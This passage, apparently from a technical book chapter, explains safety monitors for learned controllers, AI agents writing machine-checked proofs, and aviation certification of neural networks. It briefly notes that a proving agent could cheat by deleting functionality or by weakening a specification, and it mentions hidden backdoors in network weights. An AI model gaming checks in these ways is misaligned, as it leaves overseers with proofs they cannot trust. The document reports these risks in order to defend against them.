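Ordinary code can confine a language model's agent to one folder without any proof about the model. Engineers use the same idea for machines that move. They leave the learned component unverified and add a safety monitor, a simple program that watches it and switches control to a safe fallback when the machine is about to cross a limit. They can then verify the monitor and the fallback, which are much simpler than the network. This addresses the argument against learned software, which assumes that the learned component itself must be verified.

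A monitor of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting "recover" for the third time when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unproved component in this system, since nobody can prove that a pilot will stay conscious. The monitor's design doesn't depend on how the pilot works, so the same design could supervise a neural network.

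### The Simplex architecture

Most such designs descend from the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper about an aviation standard, trace the name to work by Seto and others in 1998. Lui Sha later summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller, such as a network, normally runs the machine, and nobody has to prove anything about it. A high-assurance controller serves as the fallback. It may be slow or uncomfortable, but engineers prove that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module, which they also prove, switches between the two. Each control interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, goes like this:

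1. The network proposes a command, such as a little more throttle.
2. The decision module calculates where the machine could be at the end of the interval if it carries out the command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
5. Once the machine is safe and stable again, the decision module can return control to the network.

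*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check as determining what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) includes the return of control in the last step.

The module has to predict what will happen next because a machine can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

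### Braking before an obstacle

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit at that moment. The recoverable set is a smaller group of admissible states. If the fallback takes over in any of these states, it keeps the machine inside the set from then on.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The fallback is to brake. The brakes take t seconds to act and then slow the car at a rate a. The state is recoverable if

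$$d > v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table gives this distance for a reaction time of half a second.

| Speed | Dry road (a = 7 m/s²) | Ice (a = 1 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 20 m | 97 m |
| 60 mph (26.8 m/s) | 65 m | 373 m |

The decision module has to switch slightly before the car reaches the limit, because the network could press the accelerator between two checks. At 30 miles an hour on a dry road, the exact limit is 19.6 metres. If the car can gain at most 3 metres per second every second, then in a tenth of a second it could travel 1.4 metres and reach 13.7 metres per second. It would then need 20.3 metres to stop, so the module must switch at about 21.6 metres.

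The proof that this works takes only a few lines. The car starts in a recoverable state, and the module lets a command through only if the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. When a command first fails the check, the car is therefore still recoverable and the brakes can stop it. This holds whatever the network does, even if it accelerates the car towards the obstacle. The proof also remains valid after retraining, because it doesn't depend on the network's weights. This is the kind of guarantee Parnas asks for, since it rests on physics and mathematics.

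But the proof depends on the numbers in the formula. On ice, a monitor that assumes a dry road would let the car come within 22 metres of an obstacle when it needs 97 metres to stop.

### Flight tests and a system in service

For an aircraft, the recoverable set is too complicated to write down. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, have the onboard computer simulate the fallback from the aircraft's current state. In their main design, the fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and completes the turn, the current state is recoverable. The smallest margin m in the simulation also determines how much control the pilot keeps:

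$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot} + \lambda\times\text{fallback}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta m}$$

Suppose the computer measures the margin in seconds and β is 1. The fallback then contributes 5% of the command with three seconds to spare, 90% with a tenth of a second to spare, and all of it at the limit.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested this system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed within both limits. In another, the pilot pulled for far more than the allowed 4 g. The computer never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, even though the simplified equations behind the design rule out any overshoot.

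Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. If the tests were a random sample of encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 19% of encounters. A claim that it hardly ever fails must therefore rest mainly on the proof. That proof is about a simplified aircraft, as the overshoot illustrates.

Auto GCAS has a much longer record. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and claims that it can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Experts don't always agree on what counts as a save. For the F-22, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts one and the Air Force Safety Center counts three, according to Popular Science's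 *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A count of saves also doesn't measure how often the system fails to act. Still, the record is good evidence that a monitor can rescue an aircraft from a controller that has failed completely.

There is less evidence for monitors that supervise networks. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents an aircraft system in which a network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around other traffic. The monitor predicts where both routes lead and selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no success rates. He also reports that a verifier analyzed a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found that it always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but not from an oncoming one at the minimum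 distance. A monitor can stop an aircraft from following such advice even if nobody has found the fault beforehand.

The fallback doesn't always need a proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The computer keeps a backup plan that has already passed a check, and switches to a new plan only if that plan passes too. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

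### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Early in training the network may take almost any action, which is dangerous on a real robot. Engineers can use a shield, a monitor that blocks unsafe actions, during training as well as in service.

Suppose a robot works in a corridor with a charger at one end. It can step towards the charger or away from it. Each step uses one unit of charge, or two where the floor is rough, and the robot must never run flat before it gets back. A program can compute the shield before training begins:

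1. It marks every combination of position and charge in which the robot has already run flat.
2. It marks every combination from which each available step could lead to a marked one.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

The combinations left unmarked are those with at least two units of charge for every step back to the charger. A robot five steps away with 11 units is not allowed to go further out, because it could end up six steps away with nine units when it might need 12 to get back. It may step towards the charger, which leaves it four steps away with at least nine units.

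Within these limits the network can learn whatever earns the most reward. But if the shield silently corrects every dangerous choice, the network may never learn to avoid such choices itself. Engineers then have to keep the shield in service or penalise the network whenever the shield intervenes. The calculation also needs a manageable list of states. Twenty corridor positions and 50 charge levels make 1,000 combinations, but nobody can list every possible camera image. Researchers have nevertheless tested monitored networks on real hardware. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes drone tests of networks trained to inspect spacecraft.

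### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance because the safety evidence comes from checks during operation as well as from the design process. The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard for the approach in 2017 and a revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), in 2021. The standard covers drones with a "complex function", such as a neural network, that didn't go through the usual aviation development process.

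The designer surrounds the complex function with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, at least one recovery function and a switch. The designer also sets an inner and an outer boundary. Crossing the inner boundary triggers a recovery function, which should keep the aircraft within the outer one. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the system has failed. An aircraft that the recovery function keeps between the two boundaries is still safe, even if the complex function never regains control.

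The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. If D_R is the set of situations that a recovery function can handle and D_M the set in which a monitor can detect trouble, the coverage is

$$D = \left(\bigcup D_R\right) \cap \left(\bigcup D_M\right)$$

Suppose a drone's monitor works from the ground to 400 feet, but its parachute needs at least 100 feet to open and switching off the motors is safe only below 10 feet. The drone then has no protection between 10 and 100 feet, so under the standard it may not operate there. To take off, it needs another fallback, such as an automatic landing.

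Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions need the same level of assurance that the function they guard would otherwise have needed. For the most critical functions, that is the highest level in aviation. The designer must therefore meet the same standard as before, but for much simpler software. This does not settle whether regulators will accept the result.

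### How far a monitor lowers the failure rate

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the misses have nothing to do with what caused the errors, the combined failure rate per hour is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

or one failure in 10 million hours. Now suppose that one error in 100 has a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as dirt on a camera that both use. The rate becomes

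$$10^{-3} \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}) \approx 10^{-5}$$

or one failure in about 100,000 hours. In the aviation classes, that is the difference between the limit for hazardous failures and the much looser limit for major ones. Improving the monitor would now hardly help. Even if it caught every error without a shared cause, the rate would fall by only 1%.

Separately written programs tend to fail together, and a monitor and a network can too if they share sensors, assumptions or hardware. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If that controller and its fallback run on the same computer, a crash of that computer stops both.

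Waiting for the learned component to make errors naturally is a slow way to measure how often the monitor misses them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, testers need about 300 errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole system to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. A monitor saves testing time only because engineers can prove its logic or cause errors on purpose. With 30,000 deliberate errors and no miss, they can show a miss rate below one in 10,000 for errors of that kind. In the project on a robotic arm that grasps space debris, Farrell and colleagues report that monitors detected faults the researchers had injected, but such tests cover only faults that someone has thought of.

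The network's error rate still matters. If the network erred once an hour instead of once every 1,000 hours, the combined rate would be 1,000 times higher. Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the component it supervises, and ASTM advises against using one to make up for poor design.

### Monitors that depend on learned sensing

Auto GCAS locates the ground from GPS and a stored map of the terrain. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because they move. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a successor designed to prevent both kinds of collision. The successor passed flight tests in 2017, but several years later it was still not in service, because the jets had no suitable data link for exchanging their positions.

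For a car, the braking formula needs the distance to any object in the road. If a learned detector supplies that distance and misses a pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as clear, and the proof doesn't prevent a collision. One option is to use lidar and radar, which can measure the distance to a solid object without a network to identify it. A car that brakes for every solid object in its path will brake for people, though it may also brake for an empty cardboard box. This works for avoiding collisions but not for every traffic rule. A car may have to stop for a school bus in the next lane even though the bus isn't in its path, so the monitor would have to recognise the bus and its flashing lights.

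ASTM allows the recovery function to use only data that has passed checks. The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks sensor readings against one another and against how the aircraft can physically move. These checks catch many broken sensors, but they can't detect that a pedestrian is missing from an otherwise plausible image unless another sensor has picked up the person.

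### Tasks without a safe fallback

An aircraft can't simply stop, and even a level turn is dangerous in a narrow valley. Nagarajan and colleagues propose forbidding operation wherever no fallback exists, but this may rule out the job the customer wanted done. Sometimes engineers can create a fallback instead. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. The project focused on ensuring that the drone could retrace its path and land safely.

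Medical diagnosis is harder because no answer is safe by default. Reporting a tumour that isn't there can lead to needless surgery, and missing a real one delays treatment. The usual fallback is a person. In one of Farrell and colleagues' examples, a triage system for emergency departments suggests diagnoses and tests but leaves the final judgement to a clinician. ASTM also allows a human to act as the recovery function. But a person needs time and attention to correct an error, and may accept it instead, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

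### What caution costs

A monitor that always assumed ice would keep a car safe in winter, but at 30 miles an hour it would also require 97 metres of clear road on a summer afternoon. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), designers can compute the recoverable set in advance, which needs little computing power during operation but makes the monitor overcautious, or compute it during operation, which is more precise but may be too slow for a small onboard computer.

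False alarms also add up. If a monitor checks ten times a second and one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about every three hours, and the driver behind may not expect it. ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the network and the fallback. A simple way to prevent it is to return control to the network only when the car has much more room than it had when the fallback took over.

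Auto GCAS avoids needless interventions by waiting until the last moment. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's combat aircraft, states that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. Guardrails instead intervenes gradually, blending its control with the pilot's. Singletary and colleagues prove that this blending keeps the modelled aircraft within its recoverable set, although *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes blended designs as difficult to certify formally.

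Waiting longer to switch leaves less room for errors in the model. Suppose the car's monitor switches at 21.6 metres but the brakes achieve 6 m/s² instead of 7. If the network accelerates as hard as possible just before the switch, the car will hit the obstacle at about 12 miles an hour. Switching 2.2 metres earlier would prevent the collision but cause a few more unnecessary stops.

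## Conventional software written and proved by AI

A safety monitor is ordinary code that engineers have to write and prove correct, and language models can now do much of this work. Critics of learned software object to a different use of machine learning, such as a pedestrian-detection network whose wrong answers can kill because the car acts on them. If a language model writes a braking monitor and its proof, only the monitor goes into the car. Nobody has to verify the language model, because a separate program checks the proof.

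AI's success at writing proved code does not help prove that a machine-learned pedestrian detector is correct.

### How a checker judges a proof

Programmers write machine-checkable proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by a rule on a fixed list, so checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took years. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

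With the faulty altimeter program, the process might go like this:

1. An engineer specifies that the result must be the middle of the three readings.
2. A language model submits a proof with one case for each of the six orders.
3. The checker accepts five cases and rejects the sixth.
4. The model finds the missing comparison, corrects the program and submits a new proof.
5. The checker accepts all six cases.

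The model could also get a proof accepted by weakening the specification. If the specification required only that the result be one of the three readings, the faulty program would pass, because it returns 1 for the readings 2, 3 and 1. The checker can't detect this, so people have to control the specification.

The earlier formula for tools with checks shows why an unreliable model is good enough. Here the checker catches practically every invalid proof, so the cost of an uncaught failure drops out. If a valid proof is worth b and each attempt costs k, including the check, the model is worth using as long as its failure rate stays below

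$$f = 1 - \frac{k}{b}$$

If a proof is worth $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, a model that fails 98 times in 100 still pays for itself. Using a model this way also fits the exception Parnas allows for heuristics that only speed up a search.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers finished the main proof, which is about 200,000 lines long, in 2009. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' figures of about two person-years to build seL4 and twenty to verify it. Nearly half of the twenty went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Press accounts sometimes report person-years as years. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, and the CompCert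 figure is almost certainly in person-years too.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into machine instructions. A bug in a compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

Because proofs took this much work, most software went without them. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) notes that even the largest verification projects covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines. The Rust standard library has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, so a proof that takes years would be out of date long before anyone finished it.

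Language models have sharply reduced the labour of proving software correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that took roughly 96 hours to write with a coding agent. A comparable proof had taken the same researcher several months by hand. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports moving CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks with agents working in parallel. Translating an existing proof is easier than inventing one because the hard ideas have already been worked out.

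Agents have also worked on a kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a verification of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. One of its theorems is that the file system stays consistent no matter how the running programs interleave or when the machine crashes. The project contains about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, eight times as many as the seL4 proof. Line counts are a poor measure of achievement, though, since tools generated a fifth of these lines and there is little reason for agents' work to be short.

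### Proving Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified the core of Signal's encryption in four weeks. Signal is a messaging app, and its protocol also protects messages in WhatsApp. The agents verified code from libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, after it had been compiled for Linux on Arm processors. The proof covers the machine instructions directly, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

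Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main stages:

1. Researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one.
2. Agents described in Lean what the processor's instructions do and how memory, system calls and Linux processes work.
3. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
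4. They wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that reasoning to the instructions in the compiled library.
5. Agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to examine.

The properties include confidentiality, authentication, and a limit on how much of a conversation a stolen key exposes. Signal limits the exposure by continually replacing its keys, so that nobody can work out the old keys from the new ones. These properties describe what an attacker can learn or fake, so they are much stronger than a statement that the program doesn't crash.

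Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. These lines are only 0.4% of the total, but they are about three times the length of seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make a valid proof meaningless.

As a check, the researchers put two previously corrected bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This shows that the specification rules out some bugs, but not how many unknown ones it would rule out. Even if the two were a random sample of possible bugs, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the specification rules out more than about 22% of them.

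The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic operations inside libsignal behave as specified. It doesn't cover the rest of the app, such as the screen that displays a decrypted message, and it applies to WhatsApp only where WhatsApp runs the same code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying Ars Technica, adds that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities and benefited from Signal's earlier verification work. DeepMind did not disclose the cost, so the financial saving is unknown.

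Other teams are working on those basic operations. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how researchers there turn a published standard into a formal specification, translate the program into Lean, and use AI agents to help prove that the program matches the specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and should resist attacks by quantum computers. A proof that code follows the ML-KEM standard doesn't show that ML-KEM itself is secure. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that most cryptographers believe is hard, though nobody has proved that it is.

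### Proving 123 open-source libraries

DeepMind verified one library in depth. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a broader project, OSS-Verify, which proved a simpler property for 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. They used existing test programs to avoid writing specifications.

These programs come from fuzzing, a kind of testing that runs software on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. A fuzz harness is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example as an image to decode. Fuzzing searches for a string that makes the harness crash, while OSS-Verify proves that no such string exists.

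Lim and colleagues, who examined the project in detail, describe how it does this. Software first compiles the library and harness into a single program, with added checks that turn an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour into a crash. It then generates the theorem automatically from that program and a mathematical description of the computer. In words, the theorem is:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every operating-system response in the model, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.*

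The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. A Claude agent writes the proof, which is typically about 600,000 lines of Rocq. The Rocq checker verifies it, so hardly anyone needs to read it.

The theorem covers a single-threaded program, with all library code built in, running on a RISC-V processor under a simplified Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, and many programs run several threads. A proof about the RISC-V version is good evidence, but not proof, that the same source code is correct on other machines.

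Whenever the agent found a real bug, it corrected the library and proved the new version. This meant it could cheat by removing functionality, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The developers therefore penalised changes to the code, rewarded proofs of which inputs a change affects, and audited a log of the changes.

The agents found hundreds of bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because these run faster, so they could have missed it indefinitely. These bugs are valuable even to a reader who distrusts the proofs.

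But a program that never crashes can still be wrong. A library that read every number in a file as 7 would satisfy the theorem. Some harnesses also require, for instance, that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, and for those libraries the proof covers that property too.

### A proved harness with a bug in its library

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls a library in only one way. They illustrate the problem with a small invented library that opens a block of data, copies pieces of it on request and remembers how far it has got. A request should never copy more than the bytes that remain, but the library compares the request with the size of the whole block. If a program opens a block of 64 bytes and asks for 40 bytes twice, the library allows the second request even though only 24 bytes remain.

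| Request | Bytes remaining | Bytes the library copies |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Second 40 | 24 | 40 |

The second request copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the block, which could expose a password or crash the program. A harness that opens the block, reads once and closes it never triggers the bug. The theorem about that harness is true for every input, and its proof would be valid.

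Proofs about neural networks that cover small changes to a single photograph have the same gap. Lim and colleagues measured it in 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the fuzz harness called only 22% of the functions a library offers. It called 58% for zlib, a widely used compression library, and 6.5% for the data reader cJSON. A harness that calls a function may not test it in every legal order, so these figures probably understate the gap.

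Their alternative is a verification harness, which treats its input bytes as instructions for calling the library. One byte might mean "open", another "read" and another "close". The harness skips illegal calls, such as reading before opening, but allows any legal sequence. A proof would then cover every program that uses these functions according to the rules. AI agents wrote the harnesses and people reviewed them. The harnesses use 89% of the functions on average, and running them as tests has already exposed new bugs.

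Nobody has yet proved these harnesses correct. The proof for a single read can follow the program from start to finish, but a sequence of reads can be arbitrarily long. The prover needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and remains true after every legal call. Here it would be

$$0 \le \text{position} \le \text{size of the block}$$

Every read preserves this invariant if the limit is correct. The proof fails with the faulty limit because the second read moves the position to 80 in a block of 64. Real libraries need far more complicated invariants, which the agents have to find.

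A harness of this kind is also only as good as its rules, which the agents infer from the library's code and documentation. If they misclassify a legal sequence of calls as illegal, the harness will skip it and the proof won't cover it. Human reviewers look for such mistakes, but Lim and colleagues left out two large cryptographic libraries because a harness for more than 2,000 functions would be too long to review properly.

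### What a valid proof leaves out

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI model translated zlib into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is short enough to state in full. For all data under one gigabyte and every compression level,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data}, \text{level})) = \text{data}$$

The theorem alone doesn't require the translated program to make files smaller. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the same equation. The translated program does more than that, since it also passed zlib's test suite.

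Code outside the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. The theorem about zlib was still true, but it assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

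Errors in the specification are harder to detect, because the code can still match it. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two such errors in the description of ML-KEM used by libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, and a third error in one of the library's correctness proofs. The company is in a public dispute with the library's makers, so its account may be one-sided. Still, a checker can't compare a specification with a published standard, because the standard is written for people.

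The machine model can also omit something an attacker can use. Suppose a program compares a password guess with the real password letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It always gives the right answer, but a guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the time can find the password one letter at a time. A model that describes only the results of instructions doesn't include how long they take, so a proof that uses it can't rule out the attack. Some models include timing, but few can include a cosmic ray that changes a number in memory.

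Finally, the checker could contain a bug. This is a bigger concern with AI agents than with human mathematicians, because an agent that tries millions of proofs might stumble on an invalid one that the checker accepts. De Moura answers that independent checkers can examine the same Lean proof, so a false theorem would have to get past all of them.

### Which learned functions proved code could replace

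When proofs are easy to produce, ordinary code becomes more attractive wherever somebody can specify the right answer. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, approximate an oversized table of advice. An AI agent could instead look for a compact ordinary program and prove that it matches the table at every entry. It might not find one as small and fast as the networks, but if it did, the networks would be unnecessary.

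| Task | What proved code could do | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating braking distance | Replace the network with a formula | How slippery the road is |
| Giving collision-avoidance advice | Reproduce the table exactly | Whether the table's advice is good |
| Planning deliveries | Reject plans that miss a parcel or overload a van | Whether a shorter route exists |
| Predicting when a bearing will fail | Keep estimates within a plausible range | When the bearing will fail |
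| Detecting pedestrians | Decode the image, track objects and control the brakes | Whether a person is in the road |

In the last three rows, a learned component could stay in use, with proved code around it. That surrounding code can be critical. Uber's software, for example, lost track of Elaine Herzberg's path whenever it changed its label for her. A rule that a new label must not erase an object's track refers only to data inside the program, so engineers could specify it and an agent could try to prove that the code follows it. The labels would still have kept changing, but the car could have used her earlier positions to predict her path.

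Perception software, such as a pedestrian detector, has no precise definition of correct output, unlike an image decoder, which turns a file into pixels according to a published format. An AI agent could write a detector in ordinary code and prove that it never crashes and always answers within 50 milliseconds. But without a precise definition of what counts as a pedestrian in an image, even a much better prover couldn't show that the detector never misses one.

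## What certification rules accept from machine-learned software

Some learned software already does critical work, although nobody can prove that a network never misses a pedestrian. Regulators in medicine, road transport and aviation do not require a mathematical proof. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a program to diagnose eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and driverless taxis operate in several US cities. Aviation regulators are stricter and, for now, consider learned components only for functions whose failure would at worst greatly increase the crew's workload and perhaps cause some injuries.

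### How aviation checks ordinary code

Regulators in Europe and the US judge airliner software by DO-178C, which assigns each program a level according to the worst effect of a failure. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

Most of the objectives follow from the idea that engineers should write down what the software must do, break this down into requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. They record which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code traces back to. Developers have to remove or justify any code without a requirement, because it may be an unintended function, something the program does that nobody asked for. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains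 that they must also show by testing that the software satisfies each requirement.

Testers write these tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

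Code can be wrong even when its tests achieve full coverage. The faulty program gets five rows of the altimeter table right, and testing only those rows satisfies even the level A measure. From the requirement, testers can derive a test for each of the six orders, which exposes the error that coverage misses. The method works because people can read the requirement and judge whether the tests match it.

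A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some tests and reviews with formal proofs. Airbus did this for parts of the A380's software. The supplement is optional at every level.

### Why a network's weights don't fit these rules

A traffic detector might be required to report any aircraft within two miles. If one of its weights is 0.0137, no engineer can say which requirement that weight serves, because it contributes a little to almost every answer. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who know the problem as applicants from their work at two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, name this as one of the main obstacles. The search for unintended functions fails for the same reason, since the weights that make up a hidden backdoor look like all the others.

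Coverage becomes almost meaningless. Here is the heater network from earlier as a program:

```
def heater(x):
    A = max(0, x)
    B = max(0, x - 0.5)
    return A - 2 * B
```

One run with a reading of 0.2 executes every line and correctly returns 0.2. If training had produced +2 instead of −2 in the last line, the same run would still execute every line and return 0.2, but a reading of 1 would give a power of 2, far above the limit of 0.6. A large network repeats a few such lines millions of times with different numbers, so one test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Some researchers have instead counted how many neurons the tests switch on, but Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising this count did not make tests better at finding faults.

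The code that runs a trained model is ordinary software, and a developer can certify it in the ordinary way. Only the numbers learned in training need a new approach. The committee writing the new aviation standard makes the same division. It keeps the existing software and hardware standards and adds a layer for what training produces, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324*, August 2025 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, the US and European standards bodies behind the new standard.

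### What EASA asks for instead

The European regulator, EASA, calls its replacement learning assurance. It means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and copes with inputs it hasn't seen. For a traffic detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The developer states the operating conditions, such as daylight, clear air and certain heights and distances.
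2. Engineers write requirements for the data, collect it and check the labels.
3. They train the network and freeze its weights.
4. They measure its errors on data that played no part in training.
5. They move it to the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves the same way.

The second step can take the most work. Suppose the detector has to work in 4 kinds of light and 5 kinds of weather, against 6 kinds of background, for 10 types of aircraft at 5 distances. That makes 6,000 combinations. With 100 test images for each, the developer needs 600,000. If the detector finds the aircraft in all 100 images of a combination, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 3% in that combination.

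For the fourth step, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an objective that calls for a quantifiable bound on how well the model generalises. The simplest such bound uses the test data alone. If a network gets a fraction p̂ of n independent test images wrong, then with confidence 1−δ its true error rate p under the same conditions satisfies

$$p \le \hat{p} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If a network makes errors on 2% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is below about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. Developers would like to calculate a bound from the training data and the size of the network instead, without using up test data. For large networks, however, the classical formulas usually give limits above 100%, which are useless. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years looking for practical methods for EASA, which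 has published the project's final report.

An error rate of 3.2% per image is not enough to meet the limit of one major failure per 100,000 flight hours. The developer has to show that the system as a whole meets it, for instance by arguing that the detector sees each aircraft in many frames and that errors in different frames are partly independent.

EASA also asks that developers understand the model well enough to justify its behaviour, and that pilots understand its advice. Where nobody can fully explain a network, EASA expects extra safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that "black box" systems, whose decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for such uses. Regulators who applied that view strictly would have to reject nearly every deep network.

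EASA currently accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and it accepts no learned components at assurance levels A or B, the two highest. It also does not lower the required level merely because a network is a small part of a larger system. It is not yet clear how much room this leaves for designs in which a conventional monitor supervises a network, which are attractive largely because the network can meet a lower standard. European practice therefore matches the conclusion of the argument against learned software at levels A and B, but at lower levels regulators don't accept the argument's premise that a critical function needs a proof.

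Little of this is binding law yet. EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. It has published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in August on a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the person responsible may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

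### Why the FAA wants to test the product

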